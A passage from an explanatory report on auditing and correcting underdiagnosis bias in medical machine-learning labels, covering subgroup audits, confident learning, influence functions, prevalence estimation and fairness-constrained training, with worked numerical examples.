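| 10 points | 310 | 3,100 |
| 5 points | 1,240 | 12,400 |

The illustrative population has only 1,000 sick women, so even checking every patient would not reliably reveal a gap of 5 points.

Auditors can reduce the work by choosing whom to check. Suppose they accept the recorded cases as correct, check everyone who was flagged without a recorded diagnosis, and check 1,000 randomly chosen people of each sex who were neither flagged nor diagnosed. They would check 1,570 women and 1,470 men in total, about half as many as they would need in a simple random sample to detect a 10-point gap. In the random samples, they would typically find about 21 missed cases among the women and three or four among the men. Scaling these counts up to the whole population gives a sensitivity of about 62% to 73% for women and 74% to 80% for men.

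Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from those few cases among the unflagged. If the auditors skipped unflagged people because so few are sick, they would find the women with missed diagnoses whom the model flagged, but none of those whom it also missed. The model's sensitivity for women would then appear to be 83% (680 of 820), even further from the true value than the original 80%.

Small groups make an audit uninformative even when the labels are right. Roy and colleagues audited simulated patients with 16 diseases. The smaller sex group had about 149 cases on average, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 15 points or more. Gaps between age groups averaged 11 points, but none were significant for any disease, because the smallest age group had only about 30 cases and the detectable gap was 33 points. They recommend reporting the detectable gap beside every result, so that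 readers can tell a fair model from one whose audit was too small to find a gap.

### Software that tries to identify the cause

An audit can find a gap between patient groups without showing whether the labels or the model caused it. KAISEN, the audit software that Roy and colleagues built, includes a step meant to distinguish these causes. They tested it only on synthetic data, in which they had chosen the cause.

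The step makes two measurements. For the first, it takes columns that may stand in for group membership, replaces the disadvantaged group's values with those typical of the other patients, and records how much the model's predictions change. For the second, it calculates how far the predictions are from the labels in the disadvantaged group, compared with everyone else. It then subtracts from each measurement the value found in matched data without any injected disparity. If the first measurement exceeds the second, the software attributes the disparity to the model. Otherwise it attributes the disparity to the labels, unless both measurements are close to zero, in which case it reports no material disparity.

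Roy and colleagues simulated 16 diseases three times each, giving 48 runs for every condition.

| What the researchers injected | Blamed the model | Blamed the labels | Found no material disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| A misleading input for one group | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong labels for about 40% of uninsured patients | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| A misleading input, but the software checked the wrong columns | 0 | 12 | 36 |
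| Both a misleading input and wrong labels | 21 | 27 | 0 |

In the first three conditions, the software was right in all 144 runs. When it checked the wrong columns, it was wrong in all 48 runs and gave no warning. In 36 of those runs, it reported no problem with the model, and in the other 12 it would have sent the auditors looking for label errors that weren't the cause. When both causes were present, it could name only one, so every answer missed at least one.

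A hospital could not do the subtraction that the step relies on, because it has no matched version of its data without the disparity. It would also have to know in advance which columns stand in for group membership.

The injected label errors also differ from underdiagnosis. Wrong labels for 40% of a group are easy to notice, but only 3% of women's labels are wrong in the illustrative population. Missed diagnoses can also bring predictions closer to the labels, because a model trained on the records learns lower risks, and low risks are usually closer to the labels. With the spread of risks used earlier, the average distance between prediction and label would be 0.12 for women and 0.16 for men. A test for unusually large disagreement would therefore find less of it in the group with more missed diagnoses.

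### What reporting standards and regulators ask about labels

An audit cannot reveal every label error, so auditors need to know how the labels were produced. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the STANDING Together recommendations, an international attempt to make that information public. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the 29 recommendations, of which 18 are for those who create health datasets and 11 are for those who use them.

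One recommendation asks a dataset's creators to explain who chose the labels and how they generated them. It also asks them to point out labels at high risk of bias, including proxies, labels that depend on individual judgement, and labels in which earlier research has found bias. The explanatory text gives a troponin-based heart attack diagnosis as an example of a label from an instrument, and warns that instruments can perform differently between groups.

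Under other recommendations, dataset creators should describe differences between groups in how data were measured, such as the lower accuracy of pulse oximeters on darker skin. They should also describe changes over time, such as a hospital's switch to a new troponin test. Developers should report performance in each relevant group, with its uncertainty, and investigate whether a dataset's limitations differ between groups.

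This documentation would help auditors choose a plausible range of miss rates for a sensitivity analysis. But the recommendation on labels does not include measuring the miss rate in each group. Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to prompt investigation rather than serve as a checklist, and they let regulators and funders decide whether to make them compulsory.

The American medical device regulator, the FDA, asks for more detail about test labels in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025). Companies should explain how they established the reference standard, how uncertain it is, and what they did when its result was unclear or missing. If clinicians provided the reference standard, companies should report how many there were, their qualifications, what information they saw, how they settled disagreements and how much their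 judgements varied. The FDA also asks for a plan to deal with incorrect annotations and for separate results by patient characteristics such as sex, age and race.

Answering these questions would expose some weak labels. For example, a company that used hospital diagnosis codes as its reference standard would have to defend that choice. However, the guidance has separate questions about the uncertainty of the reference standard and about performance in subgroups. A company could answer both without finding out whether its reference standard misses more disease in women.

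The FDA also says test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. This helps detect whether a model has learned the quirks of one hospital, but it doesn't help detect label errors that hospitals share. If the new sites use the same troponin limit for women and men, their labels will miss the same kinds of patients.

The guidance is not binding. It was still a draft in May 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026). The FDA has placed the final version on the lower-priority B-list of its guidance agenda.

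## Finding mislabelled records and estimating how many each group has

Experts can recheck only a small share of a large dataset, so several methods use a model's predictions to guess which labels are wrong or to estimate how much disease each group's records leave out. Very different rates of missed diagnosis can produce identical records, so every such method needs an extra assumption. That assumption may fail for the patients whose disease clinicians miss most often.

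### Confident learning

Confident learning searches for labels that contradict a model's confident predictions. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out the standard version in *Confident Learning*. This version has four steps when the labels are "disease" and "no disease".

1. Divide the records into parts, for example four. Train a model on three of them, predict the risks of the patients in the fourth, and repeat until every patient has a prediction. No prediction then comes from a model that has already seen the patient's own label.
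2. Set a threshold for each label. For "disease", it is the average predicted chance of disease among patients with that label. For "no disease", it is the average predicted chance of no disease among the rest.
3. List every patient whose prediction reaches the threshold for the label they do not have. If a prediction reaches both thresholds, the label with the higher probability counts.
4. Count the listed patients in each direction, and scale the counts to the number of records with each label. The results estimate the error rates, including the miss rate ρ.

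*Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version that ranks records by predicted probability. The estimated number of errors then also determines how many of the ranked records to treat as wrong.

The thresholds adjust to how high or low a model's predictions usually are. A fixed cut-off of 50% would find almost no missed cases of a rare disease, because few patients have a predicted risk above that.

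Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label under certain conditions, mainly that the error rate depends only on true disease status and that no prediction is far enough from its ideal value to cross a threshold. An ideal model would give every sick woman in the illustrative population a 70% chance of a "disease" label and every healthy woman a 0% chance, so all 300 missed women would reach the threshold. But a model that made these predictions could already tell sick women from healthy ones without error.

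Real risks overlap, and the method then performs much worse. The table shows how many people recorded as disease-free the method would list as probably sick in the illustrative population. The counts are based on the spread of risks used earlier, random misses and a well-fitted model that can tell women from men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases in the records | 300 | 50 |
| People listed, same thresholds for both sexes | 854 | 1,571 |
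| Missed cases among them | 96 | 25 |
| People listed, separate thresholds | 1,340 | 1,232 |
| Missed cases among them | 130 | 22 |

With shared thresholds, the method lists almost twice as many men as women, although six times as many women as men have a diagnosis missing from their records. The missing diagnoses have lowered women's scores, so fewer women reach the threshold. An auditor who compared the two totals would wrongly conclude that men's labels were worse.

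Using a separate threshold for each sex correctly indicates that more women than men are mislabelled, but the list for women is only 9% longer. Most people on each list are healthy but at high risk. If every label were correct, the method would still list 1,210 people of each sex.

The lists can still help decide whom to recheck, because about 10% of the listed women are missed cases, compared with 3% of all women recorded as disease-free. The other 170 missed cases among women are not on the list.

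### Separate models for each group

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) adapted confident learning to label bias in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*. Their method trains a separate model and calculates separate thresholds for each group. Confident learning assumes that the error rate depends only on the true label, and their version needs this to hold only within each group.

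One simulation had 10,000 people in two groups. The smaller group made up 30% of the population, and 40% of its true positives had a negative label. In the larger group, 20% of true negatives had a positive label. The features that predicted a positive also differed between the groups.

Ordinary confident learning did worse than chance for the smaller group. Removing the records it flagged left a larger share of that group's truly positive records labelled negative than removing records at random would have. The model shared by both groups had mostly learned the larger group's pattern, so the method flagged many correctly labelled positives in the smaller group as errors. Separate models for each group found far more of the real label errors.

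Li and colleagues also tested both methods on labels they had not altered, using online posts about young adults or older people. Each post had an ordinary label, from a single question about whether it was hate speech, and a more careful one, from ratings on eight dimensions such as whether it incited violence. When they treated the careful label as correct, separate models found a larger share of the errors in the ordinary labels than the shared model did, and a similar proportion of the labels each method listed were wrong. This is better evidence than a simulation, but hate speech labels and diagnoses go wrong in different ways. Using separate models also leaves less training data for each group, which could be a serious problem for a small group of patients.

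### Confident learning as a group audit

In the face experiment described earlier, Parikh and colleagues shrank the outlines for a growing share of the women. They used confident learning to compare suspected errors between groups. The method treats each pixel as a record labelled inside or outside the outline. For each image, the researchers counted the pixels where a confident prediction contradicted the label. They divided that count by the total area inside the recorded outline, the predicted outline or both, then averaged the results within each sex.

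The suspected error rate for women was 3.1% with the original outlines, 9.3% when a quarter were made too small and 15.0% when half were. For men, whose outlines did not change, it stayed between 2.7% and 3.3%. The audit also identified the direction of the errors. When half of the women's outlines were made too small, the labels seemed to leave out more pixels than they wrongly included, with a difference of 6.1% of the area.

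The signal weakened when all the women's outlines were too small. The table shows the overall suspected error rate, which the researchers seem to have calculated slightly differently from the rates for each sex. It also shows how well the model's outlines overlapped with the recorded ones, and the result of repeating the audit with the correct outlines, which a real auditor would not have.

| Share of women's outlines altered | Suspected errors, both sexes | Overlap with recorded outlines, women | Disagreement with correct outlines, women |
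|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 97.0% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| 75% | 6.2% | 87.0% | 15.4% |
| 100% | 3.1% | 93.9% | 18.4% |

Once more than half of the outlines were altered, the model learned to draw the small outline, so its outlines matched the altered labels. An auditor who saw only the recorded outlines would find almost as few suspected errors when all the women's outlines were wrong as when all were right.

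The audit was less informative on other images. Parikh and colleagues tinted some microscope images of cells and gave the tinted images looser outlines, which changed about 4% of the pixels. Before they loosened the outlines, the suspected error rate was already higher for tinted images than for untinted ones (10.2% against 7.6%), wrongly suggesting a label problem. Afterwards, the true performance gap between the two groups grew from zero to 3.8 percentage points, but the suspected error rate for tinted images stayed at about 10%, so the audit missed the small label problem that the looser outlines had introduced.

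On photographs of skin lesions, the suspected error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers changed any outlines. They could not tell whether the images of darker skin had worse outlines or were harder to outline. When they loosened the outlines on those images, the existing difference outweighed the effect of the change. A second skin dataset also had an elevated rate, but only 23 of its roughly 2,000 training images were in the darkest category present, and none showed brown or dark skin.

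### Influence functions

Influence functions approach the problem from the model's mistakes. They estimate how much each training record contributes to the model's error on a particular test patient. In principle, a developer could measure this by removing one record, retraining the model and checking the test patient again, but doing so for every record would take far too long. The approximation is

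influence of record j on patient k = −∇L(k)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(j).

Here L is the loss, and ∇L(j) is its gradient for training record j, which describes how the loss for that record changes with each of the model's internal numbers. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how strongly the rest of the data constrain those numbers. Multiplying ∇L(j) by the inverse of H estimates how the numbers would shift if record j counted slightly more. Multiplying the result by the gradient for patient k and applying the minus sign estimates how that shift would change the loss for k. A positive value means the record makes the prediction for k worse, so its label may be wrong.

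Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tested this in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*. They first used images of handwritten fours and nines, and relabelled 20% of the training nines as fours. They then averaged each training image's influence over all the test images that the model misclassified. With a cut-off of 0.5, the method flagged almost 90% of the relabelled images and only 0.40% of the others. Given the size of the dataset, that is more than 1,000 wrong labels found and about 40 false alarms.

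The result was weaker for chest X-rays. The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion in CheXpert to negative, to match the error a missed diagnosis would cause. The altered images again tended to have higher influence scores, but many correctly labelled images did too. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had altered labels. That is a higher proportion than in the data overall, but ten images are too few to establish much.

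Part of the decline probably comes from the approximation. The X-ray model had 11 million parameters, so its full Hessian would have had 11 million rows and columns. Jørgensen and colleagues calculated it for the last layer only. They also suspect that the model had not fully learned the complex structures in the X-rays.

Both experiments altered labels according to class, not patient group. All the wrong labels were nines or effusions, and no patient group was deliberately given more of them. The results therefore show how well influence functions find one-sided label noise, but not whether they find errors equally well in women and men, or whether they could measure a difference between the two groups.

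The method also needs trustworthy test labels, which these experiments had because the researchers altered only the training data. If a hospital's test records listed a sick woman as healthy and the model correctly flagged her, she would count as misclassified. The training records that contributed to this apparent error would include correct diagnoses of women like her, and the method would list those as suspected errors.

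### Estimating relative prevalence

A third approach does not try to identify individual wrong labels. It estimates how much more common a disease is in one group than in another, allowing for different miss rates. Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024) call their version PURPLE and describe it in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*. It rests on three assumptions:

- The records never list a healthy person as sick.
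- Within each group, clinicians miss cases at random.
- People with the same features have the same true risk, whichever group they belong to.

The chance of a recorded diagnosis is then r(x) × (1 − ρ(g)), as in the earlier scaling formula, where the true risk function r(x) is the same for all groups and each group has its own diagnosis rate, 1 − ρ(g). PURPLE fits both parts to the records at once, but it cannot find their absolute sizes, because doubling every risk and halving every diagnosis rate gives the same product. It can still estimate the ratio of average risk between two groups, because the unknown factor cancels.

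In the illustrative population, suppose that women and men have the same mix of features x. At every x, women have a recorded diagnosis 74% as often as men (0.70 / 0.95). PURPLE would attribute the whole difference to missed diagnoses and correctly estimate that the disease is equally common in both sexes. It could not recover the miss rates of 30% for women and 5% for men, because miss rates of 65% and 52.5% would produce the same ratio. But the ratio does imply that clinicians miss at least 26% of women with the disease, which would be the rate if they missed no men.

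The result in this example depends mostly on the third assumption. If women with the same features really had 26% less disease, the records would look identical, and PURPLE would still estimate equal prevalence. This makes the method risky for comparing heart disease between the sexes. Women have a lower coronary risk than men of the same age, and unless other features accounted for the difference, PURPLE would count it as underdiagnosis of women.

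Shanmugam and colleagues prove that if the group with more disease also has a higher risk at the same features, by a constant factor, PURPLE's estimate of the prevalence ratio between the groups is still a lower bound. For heart disease, PURPLE would then underestimate men's excess and overestimate missed diagnoses in women.

They also suggest two checks of PURPLE's assumptions. A developer can test whether a more flexible model, in which the effect of symptoms differs between groups, predicts the recorded diagnoses better, and whether PURPLE's predictions are calibrated in each group. Failing either check suggests that an assumption is wrong, but passing both proves little, because neither check would detect a constant difference in true risk between the groups.

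PURPLE recovered the true ratio in simulations where its assumptions held. Some of these simulations combined hospital patients' real diagnosis codes with a simulated disease, and in those, some earlier methods gave ratios more than four times too high. PURPLE became somewhat less accurate as the researchers raised the share of recorded cases that were false to 20%, and it made small errors when the chance of a diagnosis depended on a patient's features.

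### The test on intimate partner violence

Shanmugam and colleagues then applied PURPLE to intimate partner violence. Clinicians are thought to diagnose only about a quarter of true cases. The researchers used adult women's records from two sets of emergency visits, about 293,000 to a Boston hospital and 15.4 million from a national sample. The features were the other diagnosis codes from each visit.

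In the national sample, partner violence was an estimated 2.44 times as common among women on Medicaid as among other women. It was an estimated 1.16 times as common among women from the poorest quarter of zip codes as among the rest, and 0.87 times as common among those from the richest quarter. The recorded diagnoses alone showed no consistent trend with income. Earlier research had found that partner violence falls as income rises, so the corrected estimates are more plausible than the recorded rates. If they are right, clinicians miss more cases among poorer women.

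The estimates can only be checked against earlier research, because nobody knows which of these women had experienced violence. They also rely on features such as recorded injuries, so they will be biased if clinicians also record fewer injuries for some groups.

The Boston comparison by insurance, which gave a ratio of 2.65, is less convincing. It includes only women on Medicaid or Medicare, and most people on Medicare are older. Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge that, among patients with the same symptoms, the chance of partner violence depends on age, which breaks the third assumption.

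*Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021), which describes an early version of the method, includes a limited check on individual labels. It uses online comments, which were labelled toxic if most annotators called them toxic. Among the comments not labelled toxic, the 10% with the highest estimated risk had been called toxic by more annotators than the rest had. The estimates can therefore point to negative labels that may be wrong, at least where some annotators recognised the toxicity.

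### Consistent errors and hard cases

Confident learning and influence functions both find labels that contradict a pattern the model has learned. An error that clinicians make consistently becomes part of that pattern, as it did when all the women's outlines were too small.

The same can happen with diagnoses. Suppose that 100 women in the illustrative population share a set of atypical symptoms, and 60 of them are sick. If clinicians miss 6 of the 60, the model estimates these women's risk at 54%. With separate thresholds, confident learning then lists all 46 of these women without a diagnosis, including the 6 missed cases. If clinicians miss 54 of the 60, the model estimates the risk at 6%. The method then lists none of the missed cases and instead lists the 6 correctly diagnosed women, because their diagnosis contradicts the model's low risk estimate.

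PURPLE can fail for a similar reason, because it assumes that clinicians miss cases at random within each group. Suppose that heart attacks are equally common in women and men, and that clinicians miss exactly those without chest pain. With the Scottish trial's figures for chest pain (66% of women and 74% of men), clinicians would miss 34% of women's heart attacks and 26% of men's. Given a record of each patient's symptoms, PURPLE would instead estimate that clinicians miss heart attacks equally often in both sexes, and that heart attacks are 11% less common in women.

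These methods also mistake hard cases for wrong labels, because a correct label can contradict a confident prediction when the patient is unusual. In the illustrative population, 700 women have a diagnosis on record, and all of them are really sick. With separate thresholds, confident learning would still list 168 of them as mislabelled because their predicted risks are low, as they would be for a woman whose heart attack does not look like most of the others in the data.

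The labels a model flags as doubtful are not necessarily the ones people would doubt. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the errors that confident learning found in a standard set of everyday photographs did not match well with the errors that people recognised. If one group of patients more often has atypical disease, a model will flag more of that group's correct diagnoses as errors, even when the group's labels are as accurate as everyone else's.

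## Training methods that correct for group-specific label errors

Developers can change how a model learns from its labels even if they cannot tell which labels are wrong. Several methods do this without any verified labels, but each needs something else, such as a miss rate for each group, an assumption that disease is equally common in both groups, or a record of who was tested.

### Dividing the scores

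Random misses multiply a well-fitted model's scores by 1 − ρ, so the simplest correction is to divide each score by 1 − ρ for the patient's group. In the illustrative population, a woman's score of 7% becomes 7% / 0.70 = 10%, and a man's score of 9.5% becomes 9.5% / 0.95 = 10%. Lowering the cut-off instead, from 10% to 7% for women and 9.5% for men, would flag the same patients.

The result depends on the assumed miss rate. If the developer assumes ρ′ and the real rate is ρ, then

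corrected score = true risk × (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ′).

The table applies this to women, using the 10% rule and the spread of risks from the earlier examples.

| Real miss rate | Assumed miss rate | True risk needed for a flag | Sick women flagged, per 1,000 | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% (no correction) | 14.3% | 571 | 21% |
| 30% | 20% | 11.4% | 681 | 30% |
| 30% | 30% | 10.0% | 736 | 35% |
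| 30% | 40% | 8.6% | 791 | 41% |
| 0% | 30% | 7.0% | 848 | 48% |

In the last row, the records contain every woman's diagnosis, but the developer corrects them anyway. The hospital then overdiagnoses women. Among 10,000 women, it finds 112 more who are sick than it would without the correction, but it also raises about 1,200 more false alarms. The developer might notice the error only if some corrected scores exceeded 100%, which would show that the assumed rate was too high.

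A miss rate can come from a published study. A hospital whose heart attack labels came from the older troponin test could use the Scottish trial's miss rates (20% for women and 4% for men) and divide women's scores by 0.80 and men's by 0.96. At a hospital that already used the newer test with separate limits for women and men, the same correction would inflate women's scores by up to 25%.

A survey of true prevalence could replace an estimate of the error rate. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) notes that methods which treat undiagnosed patients as unlabelled, rather than healthy, need the true prevalence instead of an error rate. If missed diagnoses are the only label errors, either figure can be calculated from the other and the recorded prevalence. Women's recorded prevalence of 7% implies a miss rate of 30% if the true prevalence is 10%,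 but 22% if it is 9% and 36% if it is 11%.

*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) estimates each group's miss rate, ρ, from the model's predictions. A patient who is certain to be sick still has a "no disease" label with probability ρ, so the lowest predicted probability of that label in a group estimates the group's ρ. The estimate is too high if no patient is certain to be sick. Among 10,000 women in the illustrative population, the one at highest risk would typically have a true risk of about 65%. The estimated miss rates would then be about 55% for women and 38% for men, instead of 30% and 5%. Correcting with these figures would still close the gap between the sexes, because the highest true risk is about the same in both. However, the hospital would flag half of all healthy people.

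### Correcting the loss

The correction can also go into training itself. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues replace the loss with one that has the right value on average, even though the labels are noisy. Write L(sick) for the ordinary loss if the patient's label is "disease", L(healthy) for the loss if it is "no disease", and φ for the share of healthy patients whom the records list as sick. The corrected losses are

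recorded as sick: [(1 − φ) × L(sick) − ρ × L(healthy)] / (1 − ρ − φ),

recorded as healthy: [(1 − ρ) × L(healthy) − φ × L(sick)] / (1 − ρ − φ).

If the records only miss disease, φ is zero and the formulas become

recorded as sick: [L(sick) − ρ × L(healthy)] / (1 − ρ),

recorded as healthy: L(healthy).

With a miss rate of 30%, each diagnosed woman counts as 1.43 sick women minus 0.43 healthy women. The 700 diagnosed women therefore count as 1,000 sick women minus 300 healthy ones. Adding the 9,300 women recorded as healthy gives the true totals of 1,000 sick and 9,000 healthy women.

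Natarajan and colleagues also give a simpler method for classifiers with a 50% cut-off, which changes only the weight given to each kind of mistake. If missed diagnoses are the only label errors, mistakes on patients recorded as sick get a weight of (1 + ρ) / 2, and mistakes on patients recorded as healthy get (1 − ρ) / 2. For women, these weights are 0.65 and 0.35. Mistakes on patients recorded as sick get more weight because only the "healthy" labels can be wrong.

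After the researchers corrupted 40% of the training labels in simulated data, their methods were more than 88% accurate against the correct labels. The theory treats the error rates as known, but in the experiments the researchers tuned them by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that worked best on held-out data. That is a weak guide for a hospital whose held-out labels have the same errors. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need for known error rates the bottleneck in applying such corrections.

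Even with the correct label error rates, a correction that works on average can fail for rare types of patient. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) analyses models flexible enough to memorise their training labels. For these models, loss correction very probably helps with types of patient who appear often, but for rare types it has a substantial chance of doing worse than no correction.

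Suppose that 30% of sick patients are labeled healthy, 30% of healthy patients are labeled sick, and three patients with the same rare symptoms are all sick. There is a 22% chance that at least two of the three are labeled healthy, in which case the correction pushes the model further towards calling such patients healthy. With 30 such patients, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is below 1%. If the only errors are missed diagnoses, at the same 30% rate, the correction cannot push the model in that direction because it can only raise scores. It still magnifies chance variation, because it raises a group's scores by 43% whether they are based on 3 diagnoses or 3,000.

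### When a fairness constraint repairs the model

Some developers deal with biased labels by requiring the model to treat groups equally, which they can do without knowing the miss rates. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) worked out when such a constraint produces the classifier with the fewest errors against true disease status. They assumed that one group's data are accurate and the other's are biased. The table shows which constraints or corrections recover that classifier.

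| Problem in the disadvantaged group's data | Equal sensitivity | Equalized odds | Reweighting diagnosed patients | Equal share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some sick patients are absent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some sick patients have a "no disease" label | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Both, and some healthy patients may be absent too | Yes | No | No | No |

Equal sensitivity, which Blum and Stangl call equal opportunity, is therefore the only fairness criterion that works in all three cases. When positive cases are missed at random, measured sensitivity stays accurate but the measured false positive rate is distorted, so the best classifier satisfies equal sensitivity but fails equalized odds.

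Suppose, for example, that 80% of the men and 80% of the women the best classifier flags are sick, but that clinicians miss 40% of sick women and no sick men. Only 48% of the flagged women then have a recorded diagnosis, so a model trained to match the labels as often as possible would do best by calling every woman healthy. The constraint prevents this because the model would also have to call every man healthy, which would add more errors among men than it removed among women.

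The constraint succeeds only if the affected group is not too large and the disease is predictable enough. For missed diagnoses alone, the condition is

(1 − r) × (1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ρ) − η] > 0,

where r is the affected group's share of the data and η is the error rate of the best classifier. If women are half of the patients and η is 20%, the condition holds for any miss rate below 75%.

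The proof also assumes that disease is equally common in both groups, that the best classifier is equally accurate in both with its errors spread evenly, that clinicians miss cases at random, and that data are unlimited. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal prevalence may be unrealistic in some settings. It is a poor assumption for coronary disease, where women's lower risk could give them lower sensitivity at a shared cut-off even with correct labels, as in the invented X-ray example. The constraint would then add false alarms among women when there was no label error to correct.

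*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any type of classifier, provided the most accurate classifier of that type is fair and robust.

### When a fairness constraint does harm

Wang and colleagues summarise Blum and Stangl's result as applying to label noise that is uniform across groups, although in the original only one group has wrong labels. Their own warning concerns a different kind of error, in which one of two identical groups has correct labels and the other has labels that are wrong equally often in both directions. They prove that requiring equal measured sensitivity then produces a useless classifier that flags sick and healthy people at the same rate.

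The false diagnoses create the gap in measured sensitivity. If 30% of women's labels were wrong in both directions, the records would list 700 sick women and 2,700 healthy women as sick. A good model that flags 80% of sick people and 5% of healthy people would flag 695 of these 3,400 women, so its measured sensitivity would be 20% for women and 80% for men. A model that treats both sexes alike can remove that gap only by flagging sick and healthy people at the same rate.

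Wang and colleagues saw similar damage in an income dataset. They reversed 30% of women's labels at random and left men's unchanged. Without a fairness constraint, the model's false positive rate for men was 47%. Adding a constraint on sensitivity raised it to 84% and lowered accuracy for men from 80% to 73%.

"Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise" proposes two remedies. One uses Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss with separate error rates for each group, and also corrects the fairness constraint. The other, group-weighted peer loss, needs only one number per group, 1 − ρ − φ, where ρ and φ are the group's two label error rates. For each patient, it takes the ordinary loss and subtracts the loss from comparing one randomly chosen patient's prediction with another's label, so a model gains nothing by agreeing with the labels only as often as chance would allow. It then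 divides the result by 1 − ρ − φ, which gives more weight to groups with noisier labels. The basic version assumes that half of each group is sick. Otherwise, the subtracted term needs its own weight, which depends on true prevalence. The researchers tuned this weight.

They tested both remedies on five datasets about income, reoffending, credit and law school, after injecting errors in both directions. They estimated the error rates by applying confident learning within each group. The table shows results for two of the datasets. The gap is the largest difference between groups in sensitivity or false positive rate, measured against unaltered test labels.

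| Training | Income: gap | Income: accuracy | Credit: gap | Credit: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.5% | 83.8% | 0.7% | 74.5% |
| Altered labels, no correction | 8.4% | 76.1% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Altered labels, corrected loss | 1.4% | 76.0% | 11.1% | 71.5% |
| Altered labels, group-weighted peer loss | 1.7% | 75.1% | 1.6% | 70.5% |

On the income data, both remedies made the model fairer but no more accurate. The corrected loss reached 81.2% accuracy when given the true error rates instead of estimates, so much of the shortfall came from estimating the rates. On the credit dataset, which has only 1,000 people, the corrected loss widened the gap.

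Wang and colleagues also applied the remedies to labels they had not altered. On the income data, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% with the corrected loss and to 81.2% with peer loss, while the gap grew from 0.5% to between 3.5% and 3.8%. On one of the reoffending datasets, accuracy fell slightly and the gap shrank. They think this might mean those labels were already biased. They warn that correcting accurate labels can create more inequality.

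The corrected fairness constraint has a further problem when clinicians miss cases at random. It estimates true sensitivity as

(1 − ρ) × measured sensitivity + ρ × measured false positive rate.

The formula assumes that the model flags sick people recorded as healthy no more often than truly healthy people, but any useful model flags them more often. For the fair model in the earlier audit example, which flags 80% of sick people and 5% of healthy people of both sexes, the formula gives a sensitivity of 58% for women and 76% for men. Training would then try to close an 18-percentage-point gap that doesn't exist. None of the experiments would have revealed this, because none injected missed positives alone.

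### Reweighting the records

Blum and Stangl's reweighting gives each diagnosed woman more weight, so that the ratio of diagnosed to undiagnosed patients is the same for women as for men. In the illustrative population, each diagnosed woman would have a weight of 1.39. If men's records were complete, the weight would be 1.48.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, find such weights by trial and error. Their algorithm has four steps:

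1. Train a model with equal weights for all records.
2. Measure how far the model is from a chosen fairness condition, such as flagging the same share of each group.
3. If it flags too few women, raise the weights of women with a diagnosis and lower the weights of women without one.
4. Retrain the model with the new weights, and repeat from step 2.

The method assumes that the true labels meet the chosen fairness condition. If the condition is that the same share of each group be flagged, this means disease must be equally common in every group. The method also assumes that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as their bias allows, as if the people who assigned them were trying to be accurate.

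Under these assumptions, bias multiplies the odds of a "disease" label by the same factor for every woman, whereas random misses multiply the probability. The two effects are nearly the same at low risk but not at high risk. If clinicians miss 30% of women's cases at random, a weight of 1.48 corrects the score of a woman with a true risk of 10%, but a woman with a true risk of 90% still scores only 72%. Jiang and Nachum's version would be exact if clinicians instead missed about 30% of cases among women with a true risk of 10% and about 5% among those with a true risk of 90%. That pattern is plausible for a disease whose clearest cases clinicians rarely miss.

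The researchers compared their method with an unconstrained model and two other fairness methods on five standard datasets, under four fairness conditions. Their method violated the fairness condition least in 15 of the 20 comparisons, usually with some loss of accuracy. Because these tests used the recorded labels, they show that the method can enforce a fairness condition but don't show that it recovers the true labels.

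Jiang and Nachum tested the method on handwritten digits, where the correct labels were known. They changed the labels of a random 20% of training images to "2", then required the model to answer "2" for 10% of images. Accuracy against the correct labels rose from 88.2% to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on correct labels. However, 10% was the true share of twos, so the method was given the equivalent of a disease's true prevalence. The added errors were also false positives rather than missed cases.

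### Discarding suspicious records

Developers can also drop the records that look mislabelled and train on the rest. In the illustrative population, confident learning with separate thresholds for each sex would flag the records of 1,340 undiagnosed and 168 diagnosed women, and 1,232 undiagnosed and 219 diagnosed men. The table shows the effect of dropping them all.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
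| Records discarded | 1,508 | 1,451 |
| Sick patients among them | 298 | 241 |
| Miss rate before | 30% | 5% |
| Miss rate among the remaining records | 24% | 4% |

The developer loses more sick women than sick men, and the remaining women's labels are still much worse than the men's. Retraining on the remaining records would not help either. The list contains every undiagnosed woman with a true risk above about 18% and every diagnosed woman with a true risk below about 9%. The retrained model would therefore give women above the upper limit a score near 100% and women below the lower limit a score near zero, so its scores would no longer estimate risk. Scores between the limits would not change. The 10% rule would still flag the same patients, leaving the sensitivity gap the same.

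Discarding does more damage when clinicians consistently miss one kind of case. In the earlier example of women with atypical symptoms, the developer would discard the only 6 correct diagnoses, leaving no evidence in the data that such symptoms can mean disease.

### Untested patients

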